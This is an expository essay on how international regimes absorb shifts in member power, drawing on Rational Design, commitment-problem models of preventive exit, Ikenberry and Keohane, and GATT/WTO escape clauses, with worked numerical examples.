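# Design features that let international regimes absorb shifts in member power

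## What does it mean for an international regime to absorb a shift in power?

An international regime is a set of agreed rules and bodies through which states cooperate on one subject, such as trade, exchange rates or nuclear weapons. It may rest on a treaty or on a less formal arrangement. In *Structural causes and regime consequences*, Krasner (1982) gave what became the standard definition of regimes as the "principles, norms, rules, and decision-making procedures" on which the participants' expectations converge.

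Every regime has a founder, the state or small group of states whose power shaped its original terms. Founders tend to give themselves advantages such as extra votes, a veto or a permanent seat. A power shift is a lasting change in what members could gain or impose outside the regime, relative to one another. A state gains power when leaving, acting alone or joining a rival group would serve it better than before, whatever its formal rank in the regime.

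The terms of the United Nations Security Council did not adjust as power shifted among UN members. Each of the council's five permanent members can veto a resolution, and the victors of the Second World War decided in 1944–45 who those members would be. Japan and Germany, the defeated powers, later grew into two of the world's largest economies. But Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal observed in *The Rational Design of International Institutions* (2001) that both still played modest roles in the UN because they had never managed to reverse that decision.

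A larger shift is now under way. According to Stephen and Scherzinger (2026), the United States led the creation of the current order's institutions but has reduced its commitment to leading, while China has become a global power. Kruck and Zangl (2020), in *The Adjustment of International Institutions to Global Power Shifts*, name the Security Council, the World Trade Organization (WTO) and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) among the bodies under pressure to adapt.

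Making rules easier to change is not a simple solution. States value a regime because its rules stay stable long enough to plan around, and rules that changed with every shift in power would restrain nobody. But when rules stay fixed as power shifts, they match the distribution of power less and less, and pressure on the regime builds. Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal, in *Rational Design* (2001), call this a "stability/instability" paradox and rank the trade-off between stickiness and flexibility among the greatest challenges in institutional design.

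### The Rational Design framework

Much of the vocabulary for discussing that trade-off comes from the Rational Design project, a collection of articles that the same three political scientists assembled for the journal *International Organization*. Their premise is that states build institutions deliberately, to serve their own goals, so that differences in design reflect differences in the problems states face. Koremenos and colleagues compare institutions on five features:

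- membership: who may belong
- scope: which issues the rules cover
- centralization: whether a single body carries out tasks such as gathering information or judging disputes
- control: how members reach collective decisions, above all by what voting rule
- flexibility: how the rules accommodate new circumstances

Four variables are supposed to explain the choices. The first is a distribution problem, which exists when several deals are possible and states disagree about which to pick. For example, Canada and the United States may know how many salmon their fleets will catch in a season but still disagree about each side's share. The second is an enforcement problem, which exists when members have strong incentives to cheat, as they often do with arms but rarely with technical standards. The third is the number of actors, including how unequal they are. The fourth is uncertainty, which may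 concern what others are doing, what they want, or the "state of the world", meaning the consequences of actions and policies.

The project derives sixteen conjectures from these, each a prediction about one variable and one feature with everything else held constant. Nine deal with membership, control and flexibility, the features through which a regime could most directly adjust to a power shift. Contributors then compared the conjectures with eight studies of subjects ranging from aviation to prisoners of war.

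| Conjecture | Reasoning | Result |
|---|---|---|
| M1: Worse enforcement problems lead to narrower membership | Exclusion keeps the benefits from cheats | Contradicted in all three studies that addressed it, twice with qualifications |
| M2: Uncertainty about preferences leads to narrower membership | Costly entry conditions reveal who means to cooperate | Supported in two |
| M3: Worse distribution problems lead to wider membership | More members allow more trade-offs | Supported in two, weakly in a third |
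| V1: More actors mean less control for each | Many vetoes produce paralysis | Contradicted in one |
| V2: Unequal contributions lead to unequal control | Large contributors demand more say, and others grant it to keep them | Weakly supported in one |
| V3: Uncertainty about the world leads to more individual control | A veto protects against the unforeseen | Supported in two |
| F1: Uncertainty about the world leads to more flexibility | States can cooperate without locking themselves in | Supported in five |
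| F2: Worse distribution problems lead to more flexibility | Shorter commitments lower the stakes of each bargain | Supported in three, contradicted in one |
| F3: More actors lead to less flexibility | Renegotiation among many states is slow and costly | Supported in one |

Across all the conjectures, Koremenos and colleagues count nearly 70 percent of the findings as strongly positive and about 11 percent as strongly negative. This is encouraging, but the evidence is limited because contributors tested only the conjectures closest to their own material, and two of the eight studies are mainly formal models. The results are strongest for flexibility and weakest for control, which is unfortunate here because rising states usually want more control.

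Conjecture V2 bears most directly on power shifts, because if states grant votes in return for contributions, a change in who contributes should change who votes. But the conjecture concerns how votes are allocated when an institution is designed, and that allocation tends to persist. Koremenos and colleagues therefore expect long-standing institutions to give rising powers less voice, and former powers more, than a newly designed institution would. Founders also manage the link between contributions and votes. In the negotiations that created the IMF, where votes depend on contributions, the US executive limited the largest permitted contribution to what Congress would authorize, so that no other state could gain greater control.

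The editors had expected regimes to keep cheats out (M1), but they found that states rarely expel anyone. A study of river pollution gives a reason. If factories upstream are poisoning the water, a regime without the upstream state accomplishes nothing, so the victims have to bring the polluter in, and pay it to join if necessary. A rising state whose conduct worries the other members is in much the same position. Excluding it may protect the founder's votes, but it leaves the rising state's conduct unrestrained.

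F1 and F2 suggest that states expecting a power shift should want flexibility. These states do not know how the agreement will affect them in twenty years, and the longer it lasts, the harder they will bargain over its terms. The framework goes little further because its editors left power out of their explanatory variables, an omission that critics have challenged.

### Adaptive, transformative and means flexibility

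Koremenos and colleagues distinguish two kinds of flexibility. One, adaptive flexibility, gives a member relief without changing the agreement's terms. The usual example is an escape clause, which lets a member temporarily suspend an obligation under stated conditions without leaving the regime. A government facing a surge of steel imports can put up a temporary barrier while the rest of the trade regime stays in force.

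Transformative flexibility lets members change an agreement's terms. They can renegotiate the agreement or include a sunset clause, which ends it on a set date unless they renew it. Commodity agreements typically expire after five to seven years. The Antarctic Treaty has no expiry date, but it became easier to change after thirty years. Until then, any amendment needed unanimous consent; afterwards, a single member could press for renegotiation under majority rule.

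Thompson (2010), in *Rational design in motion*, adds what he calls means flexibility, where the target is fixed but each member chooses how to reach it. His example is the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate agreement that set emissions limits for industrialized states averaging 5.2 percent below 1990 levels. A government could cut emissions at home, expand the forests and soils that absorb carbon, fund either kind of project in another country, within limits, or buy credits from a state with a surplus. The European Union wanted a mandatory list of common policies, but the United States and several others resisted, and the final text lists policies only as examples.

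Thompson also proposes a rule for choosing between transformative and adaptive flexibility. Uncertainty that affects all members alike calls for transformative flexibility, because everyone will want to revise the terms as knowledge improves. When uncertainty affects some members more than others, adaptive flexibility fits better. A power shift is hard to place under this rule. It affects members unequally, which points to adaptive flexibility, but it also lasts, and a temporary suspension cannot correct a lasting mismatch. An escape clause may keep a regime going for some years, but if the shift is large, the members eventually have to change the terms.

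Members may still change the rules badly, as the later history of the Kyoto Protocol suggests. To enter into force, the protocol needed ratification by industrialized states responsible for 55 percent of that group's emissions. After the United States, with 36 percent, pulled out in March 2001, the protocol could hardly enter into force without Japan, Canada and Russia. All three used this leverage to obtain generous allowances for carbon absorbed by managed forests. Russia had already secured 17.6 million tonnes a year, but it threatened not to ratify and got 33 million, while most states had caps below one million. According to Thompson, the average required cut effectively fell from 5.2 percent to about 2 percent. He concludes that uncertainty explains the flexibility of the 1997 agreement fairly well, but that compliance costs and bargaining power explain most of what members added later.

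Weaker states have their own reasons for wanting flexibility. The Loop's *How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations* recounts how the Western powers that founded the IMF claimed higher voting weights and offered weaker countries an exit clause in return. An adviser to the US State Department reasoned at the time that the possibility of withdrawal "acts as a brake" on the large voters. *Design trade-offs under power asymmetry* finds a similar pattern in 2,090 environmental agreements signed between 1945 and 2018. The data support the prediction that flexibility clauses are more likely when an agreement combines large inequalities of power with a collective body that takes later decisions. A powerful state might capture that body and cannot easily promise not to, which is one form of the commitment problem, where a bargain fails because nobody can trust a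 stronger party's future conduct.

None of these clauses specifies who may use it, though. If a founder grants an exit right to reassure small members, a member that later grows large can still use it, and so can the founder.

### What treaty law provides by default

Negotiators do not always write rules for change into agreements. *(Re)discovering the continent*, which gives statistics on the design of international agreements, finds that the average agreement contains a withdrawal clause but no escape clause. Where a treaty has no rule, the default rules of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) apply, and these favour the existing terms.

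Article 54 allows a treaty to end, or a party to withdraw, either as the treaty provides or at any time with the consent of all the parties. Under Article 56, if a treaty has no provision on ending or leaving, a party may not withdraw unless the parties evidently intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to do so. Even then, the party must give at least twelve months' notice.

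Article 62 looks more promising for a state whose position has changed, since it covers a "fundamental change of circumstances", but its conditions are strict. The parties must not have foreseen the change, the original circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform the extent of the obligations still to be performed. A state cannot invoke the article against a treaty that establishes a boundary, or when its own breach caused the change.

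Suppose a treaty caps one navy at ten ships and another at four, and the state with the smaller navy then builds shipyards that could turn out a dozen. It might argue that the deal was based on the old balance of industry. But its obligation is still to stop at four, even though obeying now means giving up more ships that it could have built. On a plain reading, Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties gives it no way out, and the other side could add that the growth of shipyards was foreseeable.

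The procedure is also slow. Under Article 65, the state must notify the other parties and, except in cases of special urgency, wait at least three months. If anyone objects, the parties must seek a peaceful settlement. If they don't reach one within twelve months, either side may begin conciliation through the UN Secretary-General.

If a treaty has no rules for changing its terms, a rising state needs the consent of every other party to change them, including the party that gains most from the current terms. If that party refuses, the rising state can accept the terms, break them, or make threats. Flexibility clauses exist largely to give it a better option than these.

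### A test for absorption

A regime absorbs a power shift if its main members stay and its central restraints still bind after those members have redistributed control or benefits. The main members are those whose conduct the regime exists to govern, or whose resources it cannot do without. Its central restraints are the obligations that give it its purpose, such as the cap in an arms treaty rather than the duty to attend the annual meeting.

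Redistribution is part of the test because a regime can outlast a shift in power without adjusting to it. Japan and Germany remain in the United Nations and bound by its Charter, but the vetoes are still allocated as the victors decided in 1945. The Security Council has withstood their rise without absorbing it, and the grievance over the vetoes remains.

A regime's legal survival is weak evidence that it has absorbed a shift in power. Under Article 55 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, a multilateral treaty does not end merely because its membership falls below the number it needed to enter into force, unless its own terms provide otherwise. A regime can lose its largest members and keep its secretariat, budget and place in the treaty series. It can also keep its members by requiring almost nothing of them, a failure that is harder to detect. Kyoto had some of both problems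 in 2001, when the largest emitter had left and keeping the next largest required a much weaker limit. That case involved a shift in negotiating leverage more than in lasting power, but a regime that made the same kind of concession to keep a rising state would survive in name only.

The test is hard to apply because compliance alone does not show that a restraint binds. A state may comply with a limit it would never have reached. For a few years after 1997, Russia was well within its Kyoto target and accumulating credits to sell. Thompson attributes this to economic stagnation, not to any effort or change of policy by Russia. Better evidence comes from cases where a member clearly wanted to do what the rules forbade, had the means to do it, and held back.

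## Why can a shift in power break an agreement that benefits every member?

A rising member may break a regime because it finds its share too small, but the founder may break it first, while it is still strong, even when both sides would do better by keeping it. The explanation comes from research on why rational governments sometimes go to war instead of reaching an agreement. War destroys lives and wealth, so both sides would have gained by agreeing beforehand to something similar to the settlement the war produces.

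Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) gives two main reasons why states can fail to reach or keep a deal that benefits both. First, each government has private information about its own strength and resolve that it has reasons to hide or exaggerate, so the two sides may never find a deal that suits both. Second, states face a commitment problem because no authority above them can hold one to a deal that it will later have a reason to break.

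Fearon's leading example of a commitment problem is preventive war, in which a declining state attacks before its rival grows stronger. The declining state fears the peace it would have to accept later, when the rival can demand more, even if it does not expect the rival to attack. The rival may sincerely wish to promise moderation, and the declining state may believe it is sincere, but both know that the rival will be able to get better terms once it is stronger, and will ask for them.

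In 1914, German leaders believed that Russian military power was growing dangerously. A stronger Russia could have pursued a bolder policy in the Balkans, which Austrian and German leaders thought would threaten the stability of Austria-Hungary. Russia might have gained by promising restraint, but in Fearon's view the promise was "so obviously unenforceable as to not be worth proposing". Fear of a stronger Russia made German leaders much more willing to risk war, but Fearon does not think it caused the war alone, since they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down.

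*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) states the mechanism more generally. Two parties divide a stream of benefits over time, and neither can bind itself to a future division. Each can use its power to lock in a share, but doing so wastes part of the total. If power shifts too far and too fast, the bargain fails. Powell finds this pattern in models of coups, civil wars, and politicians who protect a policy from their opponents by placing it deep in a bureaucracy. Since war is only one case, the same reasoning should apply to an international regime, where a member uses its power by leaving.

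### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a regime has two members, a founder and a rising member, and yields total benefits of 1 per period. The founder's relative power is *p*. If the regime breaks, the founder gets *p* − 0.1 per period and the rising member gets 1 − *p* − 0.1. These amounts, which each could obtain without the regime, are their outside options. Each member loses 0.1 from a break, so together they lose 0.2 per period whatever the balance of power.

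Suppose the founding treaty fixes the founder's share at 0.7. The rising member receives 0.3 and would get 0.9 − *p* by leaving, so it stays until *p* falls below 0.6. If *p* is 0.5, for instance, it would leave because it could get 0.4 on its own.

An updating rule, which changes members' shares as some measured quantity changes, can prevent such a break. Both members do at least as well under the agreement as they would after a break if the founder's share is between *p* − 0.1 and *p* + 0.1. If the share equals *p*, neither has a reason to leave at the current balance of power, however far that balance has moved.

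The difficulty starts when the members look ahead. Suppose both know that *p* will fall from 0.7 to 0.5 next period and stay there, and that their discount factor is 0.9, so they value a benefit one period away at nine-tenths of the same benefit today. A payment of 0.1 in every period is then worth 1 in total if it starts now, and 0.9 if it starts next period.

If the founder breaks the regime now, it secures 0.6 per period, worth 6. If it stays and its share follows *p*, it gets 0.7 now and 0.5 in every later period, worth 0.7 + 4.5 = 5.2. The founder therefore leaves, even though the rule would have kept both members content in each period considered separately.

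To keep the founder in, the rising member has to offer it more. The most it can give up in the first period is everything, which is worth 1 to the founder. The founder will then stay only if its later share *s* satisfies 1 + 9*s* ≥ 6, so it needs a guarantee of at least 0.556. The rising member will be able to get 0.4 by leaving after the shift, so it will honour a founder's share of up to 0.6. Any guarantee between 0.556 and 0.6 therefore works. If the founder instead keeps its usual 0.7 in the first period, a guarantee of about 0.589 is enough, which is still below 0.6.

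A larger fall closes the gap between the two figures:

| *p* after the shift | Rising member's outside option | Largest founder's share it will honour | Smallest share the founder needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.556 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.556 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.556 |

The founder's minimum stays the same because it depends on what the founder can lock in today. But if *p* falls to 0.4, the rising member will honour only 0.5. Even if it sincerely promises 0.556, the founder has no reason to believe that the promise will last. The founder therefore breaks the regime, and the two together lose 0.2 in every period from then on.

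Powell's general condition gives the same result. A bargain must fail when the discounted rise in what the party gaining power can lock in exceeds the bargaining surplus. The surplus is the total value of cooperation minus what both parties can lock in today. Here the total is worth 10, and the founder can lock in 6 and the rising member 2, so the surplus is 2. If *p* falls to 0.5, the rising member will be able to lock in 4, and the discounted rise is 0.9 × 4 − 2 = 1.6, which is below the surplus. If *p* falls to 0.4, the rise is 0.9 × 5 − 2 = 2.5, which exceeds the surplus, so the bargain fails. It fails whenever *p* falls below about 0.456.

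One way to save the bargain when *p* falls to 0.4 is to raise the rising member's cost of leaving. If that cost goes up from 0.1 to about 0.156, the member's outside option drops to 0.444, and it will honour the 0.556 that the founder needs. The cost might come from losing access to shared equipment, or from other members retaliating on other issues.

A regime facing a large power shift needs several kinds of rule. Updating satisfies the rising member, guarantees satisfy the founder, and rules that impose a loss on members who leave make the guarantees credible. The United States, for example, obtained guarantees in Intelsat, the international satellite consortium. But these rules can also work against each other. If leaving imposed a loss of 0.3 on the rising member, the founder could keep its original 0.7 even at a *p* of 0.4. The regime would then withstand the shift without absorbing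 it, much as the Security Council has done, and the rising member would have good reason to look for a way out that involved a smaller loss. The quality of such alternatives is central to the political scientist Phillip Lipscy's theory of institutional change.

### What the result depends on

The speed of a shift in power matters as well as its size. Suppose *p* falls from 0.7 to 0.4 in three equal steps instead of one. The founder could take the whole benefit for three periods and half of it after that. This is worth about 6.36 to the founder, more than the 6 it gets by leaving. The rising member would also prefer to wait, since its share after the shift makes up for receiving nothing in the first three periods. A slow decline gives the rising member more time to compensate the founder before its own demands grow.

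Patience hurts cooperation here, although it usually helps. The more the founder cares about the distant future, the less a generous first payment can make up for a smaller share later. With a discount factor of 0.9, the regime can survive a sudden fall in *p* of up to about 0.244. As the discount factor approaches 1, that limit shrinks towards 0.2.

For regimes, the weakest assumption seems to be that breaking now locks anything in. A state that wins a war may eliminate its rival, but when a founder leaves a trade or technology regime, its outside option usually keeps shrinking as its power declines. If so, leaving when *p* is about to fall to 0.5 brings 0.6 now and 0.4 afterwards, which is worth 4.2, less than even the simple updating rule (5.2). The founder has a motive to leave early only if leaving preserves some of its advantage. It might, for instance, build a rival body that other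 states would find hard to quit, or sign long contracts while its terms are still the best available.

There are other possible solutions. Fearon points out that a rising state may have an incentive to hand over or limit the sources of its new strength, because this can save it from attack. He sees an example in the old European practice of "compensation", under which a state that gained territory was expected to let its neighbours make matching gains. The problem would also disappear if the declining state could commit to fighting later rather than accepting worse terms. In the example, the founder would have to threaten to leave when *p* is 0.4 unless it received 0.556. But nobody would believe the threat, because leaving would give the founder only 0.3.

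Some concessions make the problem worse because they add to the recipient's power. In 1939 Stalin asked Finland for small islands in the Gulf of Finland, which he seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. The Finnish government refused, largely because it expected him to use the islands to press for more, and the Winter War followed. A regime can face a milder form of this problem when it gives a rising member votes that help that member win further votes, or technology that helps it catch up. According to Powell, such concessions need not break the agreement if each one shifts the balance of power only slightly, because the parties can keep adjusting. The danger is a single concession that shifts it a long way.

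### Why would a founder bind itself?

Ikenberry (2000) argues in *After Victory* that a founder at the height of its power would be short-sighted to avoid rules altogether and take what it can. He studies the settlements after major wars, when the winner has gained what he calls a "windfall" of power. The winner can dominate weaker states, abandon them, or try to turn its temporary advantage into a lasting order. To build that order, it has to persuade weaker states that it will neither dominate nor abandon them. It therefore accepts limits on its own power, and in return they accept institutions that favour it and are hard to leave. Ikenberry calls this strategic restraint.

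In the worked example, the regime fails when *p* is about to fall to 0.4 because the founder is tempted to leave early. If the founder's own cost of leaving were 0.15 instead of 0.1, breaking now would lock in only 0.55 per period, worth 5.5 in total. Staying, with everything in the first period and half afterwards, is also worth 5.5, so the founder would gain nothing by leaving early. A founder can thus protect the bargain by raising its own cost of leaving. This restraint also gives weaker states a reason to join. Ikenberry notes that they might otherwise wait, since a state that expects the leader to decline can hope for better terms later.

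Ikenberry's main case is the United States after 1945. Between 1944 and 1951 it led the creation of the IMF and the World Bank, the United Nations, NATO and a security treaty with Japan. These arrangements survived the end of the Cold War, although many observers had expected Western cooperation to weaken once the Soviet threat was gone. Ikenberry thinks democracies are better at binding themselves, partly because outsiders can see how they make decisions and can lobby them. He argues that Britain's attempt at a general security guarantee in 1815 failed largely because the states involved were not democracies and could not make binding commitments.

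The main objection is that a powerful state cannot bind itself. Glaser (2019), in *A Flawed Framework*, argues that such a state cannot effectively constrain its use of force when the stakes are high enough. He argues that the Soviet threat explains NATO's cohesion during the Cold War without any need for binding. Schweller (2001), in *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, also doubts that interlocking institutions limit a dominant state's power.

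Glaser is persuasive about questions of survival, where no plausible loss from leaving would be large enough to keep a member in. But a guarantee can work without making it impossible to leave. In the example, raising the loss from leaving by about 0.05 is enough, and institutions might well add that much when the stakes are ordinary. The Soviet threat also cannot explain why NATO continued after the Soviet Union was gone.

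A more serious weakness is that Ikenberry's evidence is about a founder that was getting stronger. By his own account, the end of the Cold War left the United States further ahead of its nearest rival than any leading state had been in three centuries. NATO's survival is therefore some evidence of whether weaker states will stay with a dominant founder, but little evidence of whether a founder in decline will keep its word. Institutions that bind allies also do not restrain a rival that never joined them. Glaser points out that the Soviet Union was outside the main Western institutions, as China is outside the American alliances in Asia.

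In *Reflections on After Victory* (2019), Ikenberry revisited his argument in light of the Iraq War, the rise of China and what he calls the first Trump administration's "radical assault" on the postwar order. The United States could attack institutions it had founded, which is awkward for a theory of binding. But this doesn't show that the administration was acting on the logic of preventive exit. Powell describes another route, in which the faction in power breaks a deal that benefits the country as a whole because doing so improves its own chances of staying in office. Exit costs that fall on the country may do little to deter such a government.

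### Can a regime outlast its founder's dominance?

In *After Hegemony*, Keohane (1984) asks what happens after the founder's lead has shrunk. He was answering a pessimistic view that spread after the collapse of Bretton Woods, the postwar system of fixed exchange rates centred on the dollar. Cohen (2008) recounts in *International Political Economy* that many saw the collapse as the beginning of the end of American dominance and feared that economic regimes would weaken as American power declined.

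Keohane replies that regimes are easier to maintain than to create, so they can survive under conditions too poor to have started cooperation. Creating a regime takes long negotiation among governments that know little about each other's intentions. Once it exists, officials meet regularly, learn what their counterparts are likely to do, and can reach new agreements with less effort. Members cannot recover the effort they spent building the regime, so they may keep an imperfect one even if all of them would prefer somewhat different rules.

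Keohane also explains why members obey rules that hurt them on a particular issue. A government might want an illegal import quota to protect its manufacturers of nuts and bolts, but other states could respond by closing their markets to its semiconductors or by trusting it less in the next negotiation. These links between issues give members more to lose by leaving. Keohane does not rely much on formal punishment. By the time he wrote, members of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the forerunner of the WTO, had used its retaliation provisions only once, and without effect.

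The record of the 1970s partly supports him. The United States broke the Bretton Woods rules on its own in August 1971, but the main trade and monetary organizations survived. Industrialized countries' export volumes fell only in the severe recessions of 1975 and 1982–83, and in every other year they grew faster than output. Protection increased, but governments often arranged it through "voluntary" limits on exports, which got around the trade rules without openly breaking them.

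The objection is that a regime that survives a shift in power may only be delaying its breakdown. The political scientist Robert Gilpin, whose view Ikenberry summarizes, holds that an order reflects the distribution of power at the time. As power shifts, conflict builds until a major war, and the winners then write new rules. Keohane concedes part of this. He expects a long "lag" between the decline of American power and the disruption of regimes, and he accepts that a government would rationally abandon an isolated regime once some feasible alternative served it better.

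Evidence from the 1970s and 1980s cannot settle the dispute, because the American decline did not continue. In *After Hegemony Cooperation is Still Possible*, Keohane (2016) recalls that he had argued the United States had lost its hegemonic position, yet by 2000 Ikenberry was describing it as the world's lone superpower. Keohane also thought that neither Europe nor Japan was likely to replace it, so no rising member could offer a complete alternative to the existing regimes. His argument is strongest for moderate declines like this one. It gives good reason to think that states lose more by leaving a regime as it ages, but no reason to think that this loss grows as fast as what a determined rising state could gain outside the regime.

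### What changes when the decline is uncertain?

Founders seldom know whether or how far they will decline, and this uncertainty can make agreement easier. Suppose *p* has an even chance of falling from 0.7 to 0.4 next period and otherwise stays at 0.7 permanently. The members agree to give the founder 0.7 for as long as its lead lasts and 0.5 if it loses that lead. This agreement is worth 0.7 + 9 × 0.6 = 6.1 to the founder, slightly more than the 6 it could lock in by leaving. The same fall, if certain, would have broken the regime. Under these terms, the founder leaves only if it thinks the chance of the fall is above about 56 percent.

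However, the founder's later share has to depend on whether its power falls. A fixed share large enough to keep the founder in the agreement would drive out the rising member if the founder declined, and a share of 0.5 in both cases would be too small to keep the founder. Uncertainty therefore makes a rule that updates the shares more valuable, and gives the founder a reason to accept one early, before forecasts of its power worsen. News that makes decline look likely can quickly change the founder's calculation and break a regime before any power has shifted.

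Uncertainty does more harm when the members disagree about *p*. The founder insists on at least its own estimate of *p* minus 0.1, and the rising member on at least 0.9 minus its own estimate. If the founder's estimate is more than 0.2 above the rising member's, these minimum demands add up to more than 1, and no division will satisfy both.

States that disagree about their relative power may find it hard to settle the disagreement by talking. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan an even chance if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew more about the quality of its own army, but Russia held out for terms that it was not strong enough to get. Fearon explains that Russia had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and that revealing the war plan that justified them would have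 made the plan less likely to work.

The same difficulty can lead a state to seek a confrontation to settle the question. Fearon notes that a rising state may fight to show that it is stronger than others realize, and that a state in apparent decline may fight to show that it is still stronger than they think. In a regime, the equivalent would be a walkout, or a threat of one, meant to prove that a member can manage alone. An updating rule can reduce the need for such tests if it relies on measures all members can observe, such as trade volumes or financial contributions. It will help less where states keep the most important capabilities secret.

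## When do escape clauses keep members in?

An escape clause temporarily suspends one of a regime's terms, whereas an updating rule changes the terms permanently. *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner 2001), one of the Rational Design studies, defines an escape clause as any provision that lets a country suspend previously negotiated concessions without violating or ending the agreement.

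An escape clause leaves the obligation in place. A member that uses one has to meet a condition and usually bear some burden, and the others expect it to comply again later. Other devices also free a state from an obligation. A withdrawal clause releases a member from everything, but the member gives up its place in the regime. A reservation lets a state exclude or alter a provision for itself when it joins, with no later emergency needed to justify it. A standing exception permanently places some kind of conduct outside the rules. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 put no limit on surface warships of 600 tons or less, so a navy could build any number of them without giving a reason.

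### What should an escape cost?

In Rosendorff and Milner's model, two countries trade with each other. Each government cares about consumers, who want low prices, and about domestic firms, which gain from trade barriers at home and lose from barriers abroad. The firms' political weight changes at random from one period to the next, perhaps because of a sudden fall in import prices or a change in campaign finance law. Each government knows how much pressure it is under now, but not how much the other is under or what either will face later.

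Both governments do better if both keep barriers low than if both raise them, but each does best by raising its own while the other keeps its barriers low. If the situation repeats, they can cooperate by threatening permanent retaliation against anyone who cheats. The threat works only if the largest temptation to cheat that can arise is smaller than the value of future cooperation. If pressure to raise barriers is sometimes extreme, a government will eventually give in and the agreement will end, even though both sides would have liked to resume it a year later.

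An escape clause also lets a government raise its barriers, accept a visible penalty, and return to cooperation in the next period without suffering retaliation. The government uses the clause when its gain from breaking the rule is larger than the penalty, and otherwise obeys. But if the penalty is so large that governments would rather abandon the agreement for good, nobody uses the clause, and a severe shock ends the agreement as if the clause did not exist.

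A government will pay for using an escape clause without being forced, because it wants to keep its partners' cooperation. The institution only has to check that the member has paid and tell the others.

An example shows how what a member must give up to use an escape clause can be set too high or too low. Suppose when one member raises its trade barriers, the other loses 10 in that period. The member raising them gains 1 in a quiet period, 3 when an industry is complaining and 9 in a crisis. Half of all periods are quiet, 30 percent bring complaints and 20 percent bring a crisis, independently for each member. The governments may soon be out of office, so their discount factor is only 0.5.

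If the agreement collapses, both members keep their barriers up permanently. Each then gains 3.2 per period on average and loses 10, a net loss of 6.8. With a discount factor of 0.5, all future periods together count for as much as the present one, so a government weighs collapse as a loss of 6.8. This deters it from taking a gain of 3 but not a gain of 9. As in Rosendorff and Milner's model, a member that uses the escape clause takes a loss, none of which goes to the other member.

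| Price of escape | When a member escapes | Average loss per member, compared with full obedience | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Complaints and crises (half of all periods) | 3.3 per period | The agreement lasts, but each member obeys only half the time |
| 4 | Crises only (one period in five) | 1.0 per period | The agreement lasts, and each member obeys four-fifths of the time |
| 8 | Never | 6.8 per period after the collapse | The first crisis ends the agreement |

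If the price of using the escape clause is above 5.5, a government in a crisis would rather end the agreement than pay. At a price of 8, for example, there is a 36 percent chance in every period that at least one member has a crisis, so the agreement has about one chance in nine of lasting five periods. Prices between 3 and 5.5 avoid both this failure and the one that occurs below 3.

Rosendorff and Milner find that an escape clause can sustain cooperation however little governments care about the future, provided the penalty for using it is below a ceiling. This result is weaker than it sounds because impatience lowers the ceiling, so very impatient governments can sustain only a clause with a low penalty, which they will use often. The model also counts periods when a government uses the clause and accepts the penalty as cooperation.

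A penalty for using an escape clause also deters false claims. Without one, a government could invent a crisis, because it knows its own domestic pressure better than its partners do. Bagwell and Staiger (2005) also analyse this situation in *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure, and the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade*. Even a well-chosen penalty may not be enough, because the pressure may depend on the clause itself. *Endogenous Politics and the Design of Trade Institutions* criticizes the usual assumption that political pressure comes from outside the agreement. An industry that knows relief is available has more reason to lobby for it, so a clause that is easy to use may create some of the pressure it was supposed to relieve.

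Rosendorff and Milner argue that escape clauses in fixed exchange rate systems have sometimes been too easy to use and sometimes too hard. Under Bretton Woods, a country could devalue to correct a "fundamental disequilibrium". The phrase was so vague that governments relied on it often and, in Rosendorff and Milner's view, cooperated little. Europe's Exchange Rate Mechanism, which kept currencies within agreed bands, had the opposite problem. Its members made realignment harder as they moved towards monetary union, and Britain and Italy left in 1992.

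### How the trade regime set the price

Article XIX of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) lets a member raise barriers when imports cause serious injury to a domestic industry. Under the original rules, the member had to compensate the exporting countries, typically by lowering other barriers, or accept equivalent retaliation. It also had to meet the strictest standard of proof of any GATT safeguard.

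Governments seem to have found the compensation required under the escape clause, Article XIX, too burdensome. Rosendorff and Milner report that members invoked it only 150 times between 1950 and 1994. They used the antidumping rules, which allow duties on imports sold at "less than fair value", more than two thousand times after 1970. In the United States, industries never averaged more than eleven escape clause filings a year, while their antidumping and anti-subsidy filings reached an average of 92 a year in the early 1980s. An antidumping duty requires no compensation, because the importing country accuses the exporter of unfair trade.

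The "voluntary" export limits that Keohane described were another cheap substitute. An exporter that agreed to sell less could charge more for each unit, which partly compensated it without any formal procedure. The importing country still lost the revenue that a tariff would have brought to its treasury.

These figures fit the prediction that members use an escape clause less when they must give up more to use it, but they do not isolate that effect. Antidumping and Article XIX cover different complaints, and some antidumping cases would have existed no matter what Article XIX required members to give up.

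In the Uruguay Round, the negotiations that created the WTO, governments tried to bring members back to the official escape clause. The new Agreement on Safeguards banned voluntary export restraints and removed the right to retaliate during the first three years of a safeguard, so members could get short-term relief without facing retaliation. After three years they risked retaliation, and they had to end the safeguard after four years, or eight with an extension.

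The reform did not work well. Negotiators had eased one burden of using safeguards, but the risk of losing a legal case still made them hard to use. According to *The commitment/flexibility tradeoff in trade agreements*, the WTO's Dispute Settlement Body overturned many safeguards, and governments continued to prefer antidumping because its requirements were less rigorous. The paper argues that weaker flexibility has made it harder to sustain cooperation among the major trading countries.

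### Do states with an escape device commit to more?

If escape clauses make commitments safer, states that can use one should be more willing to join and should promise more. Kucik and Reinhardt (2008) tested this on the GATT and the WTO in *Does Flexibility Promote Cooperation?*, treating antidumping as the regime's main flexibility provision. A government needs a domestic antidumping mechanism to use that provision, so they compared governments that had one with those that did not.

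States with a mechanism were significantly more likely to join the WTO. They also agreed to lower ceilings on the tariffs they may charge, and the tariffs they actually charged were lower. A government could accept a strict ceiling only because it expected to get around it, so the lower actual tariffs suggest that the extra cooperation was real.

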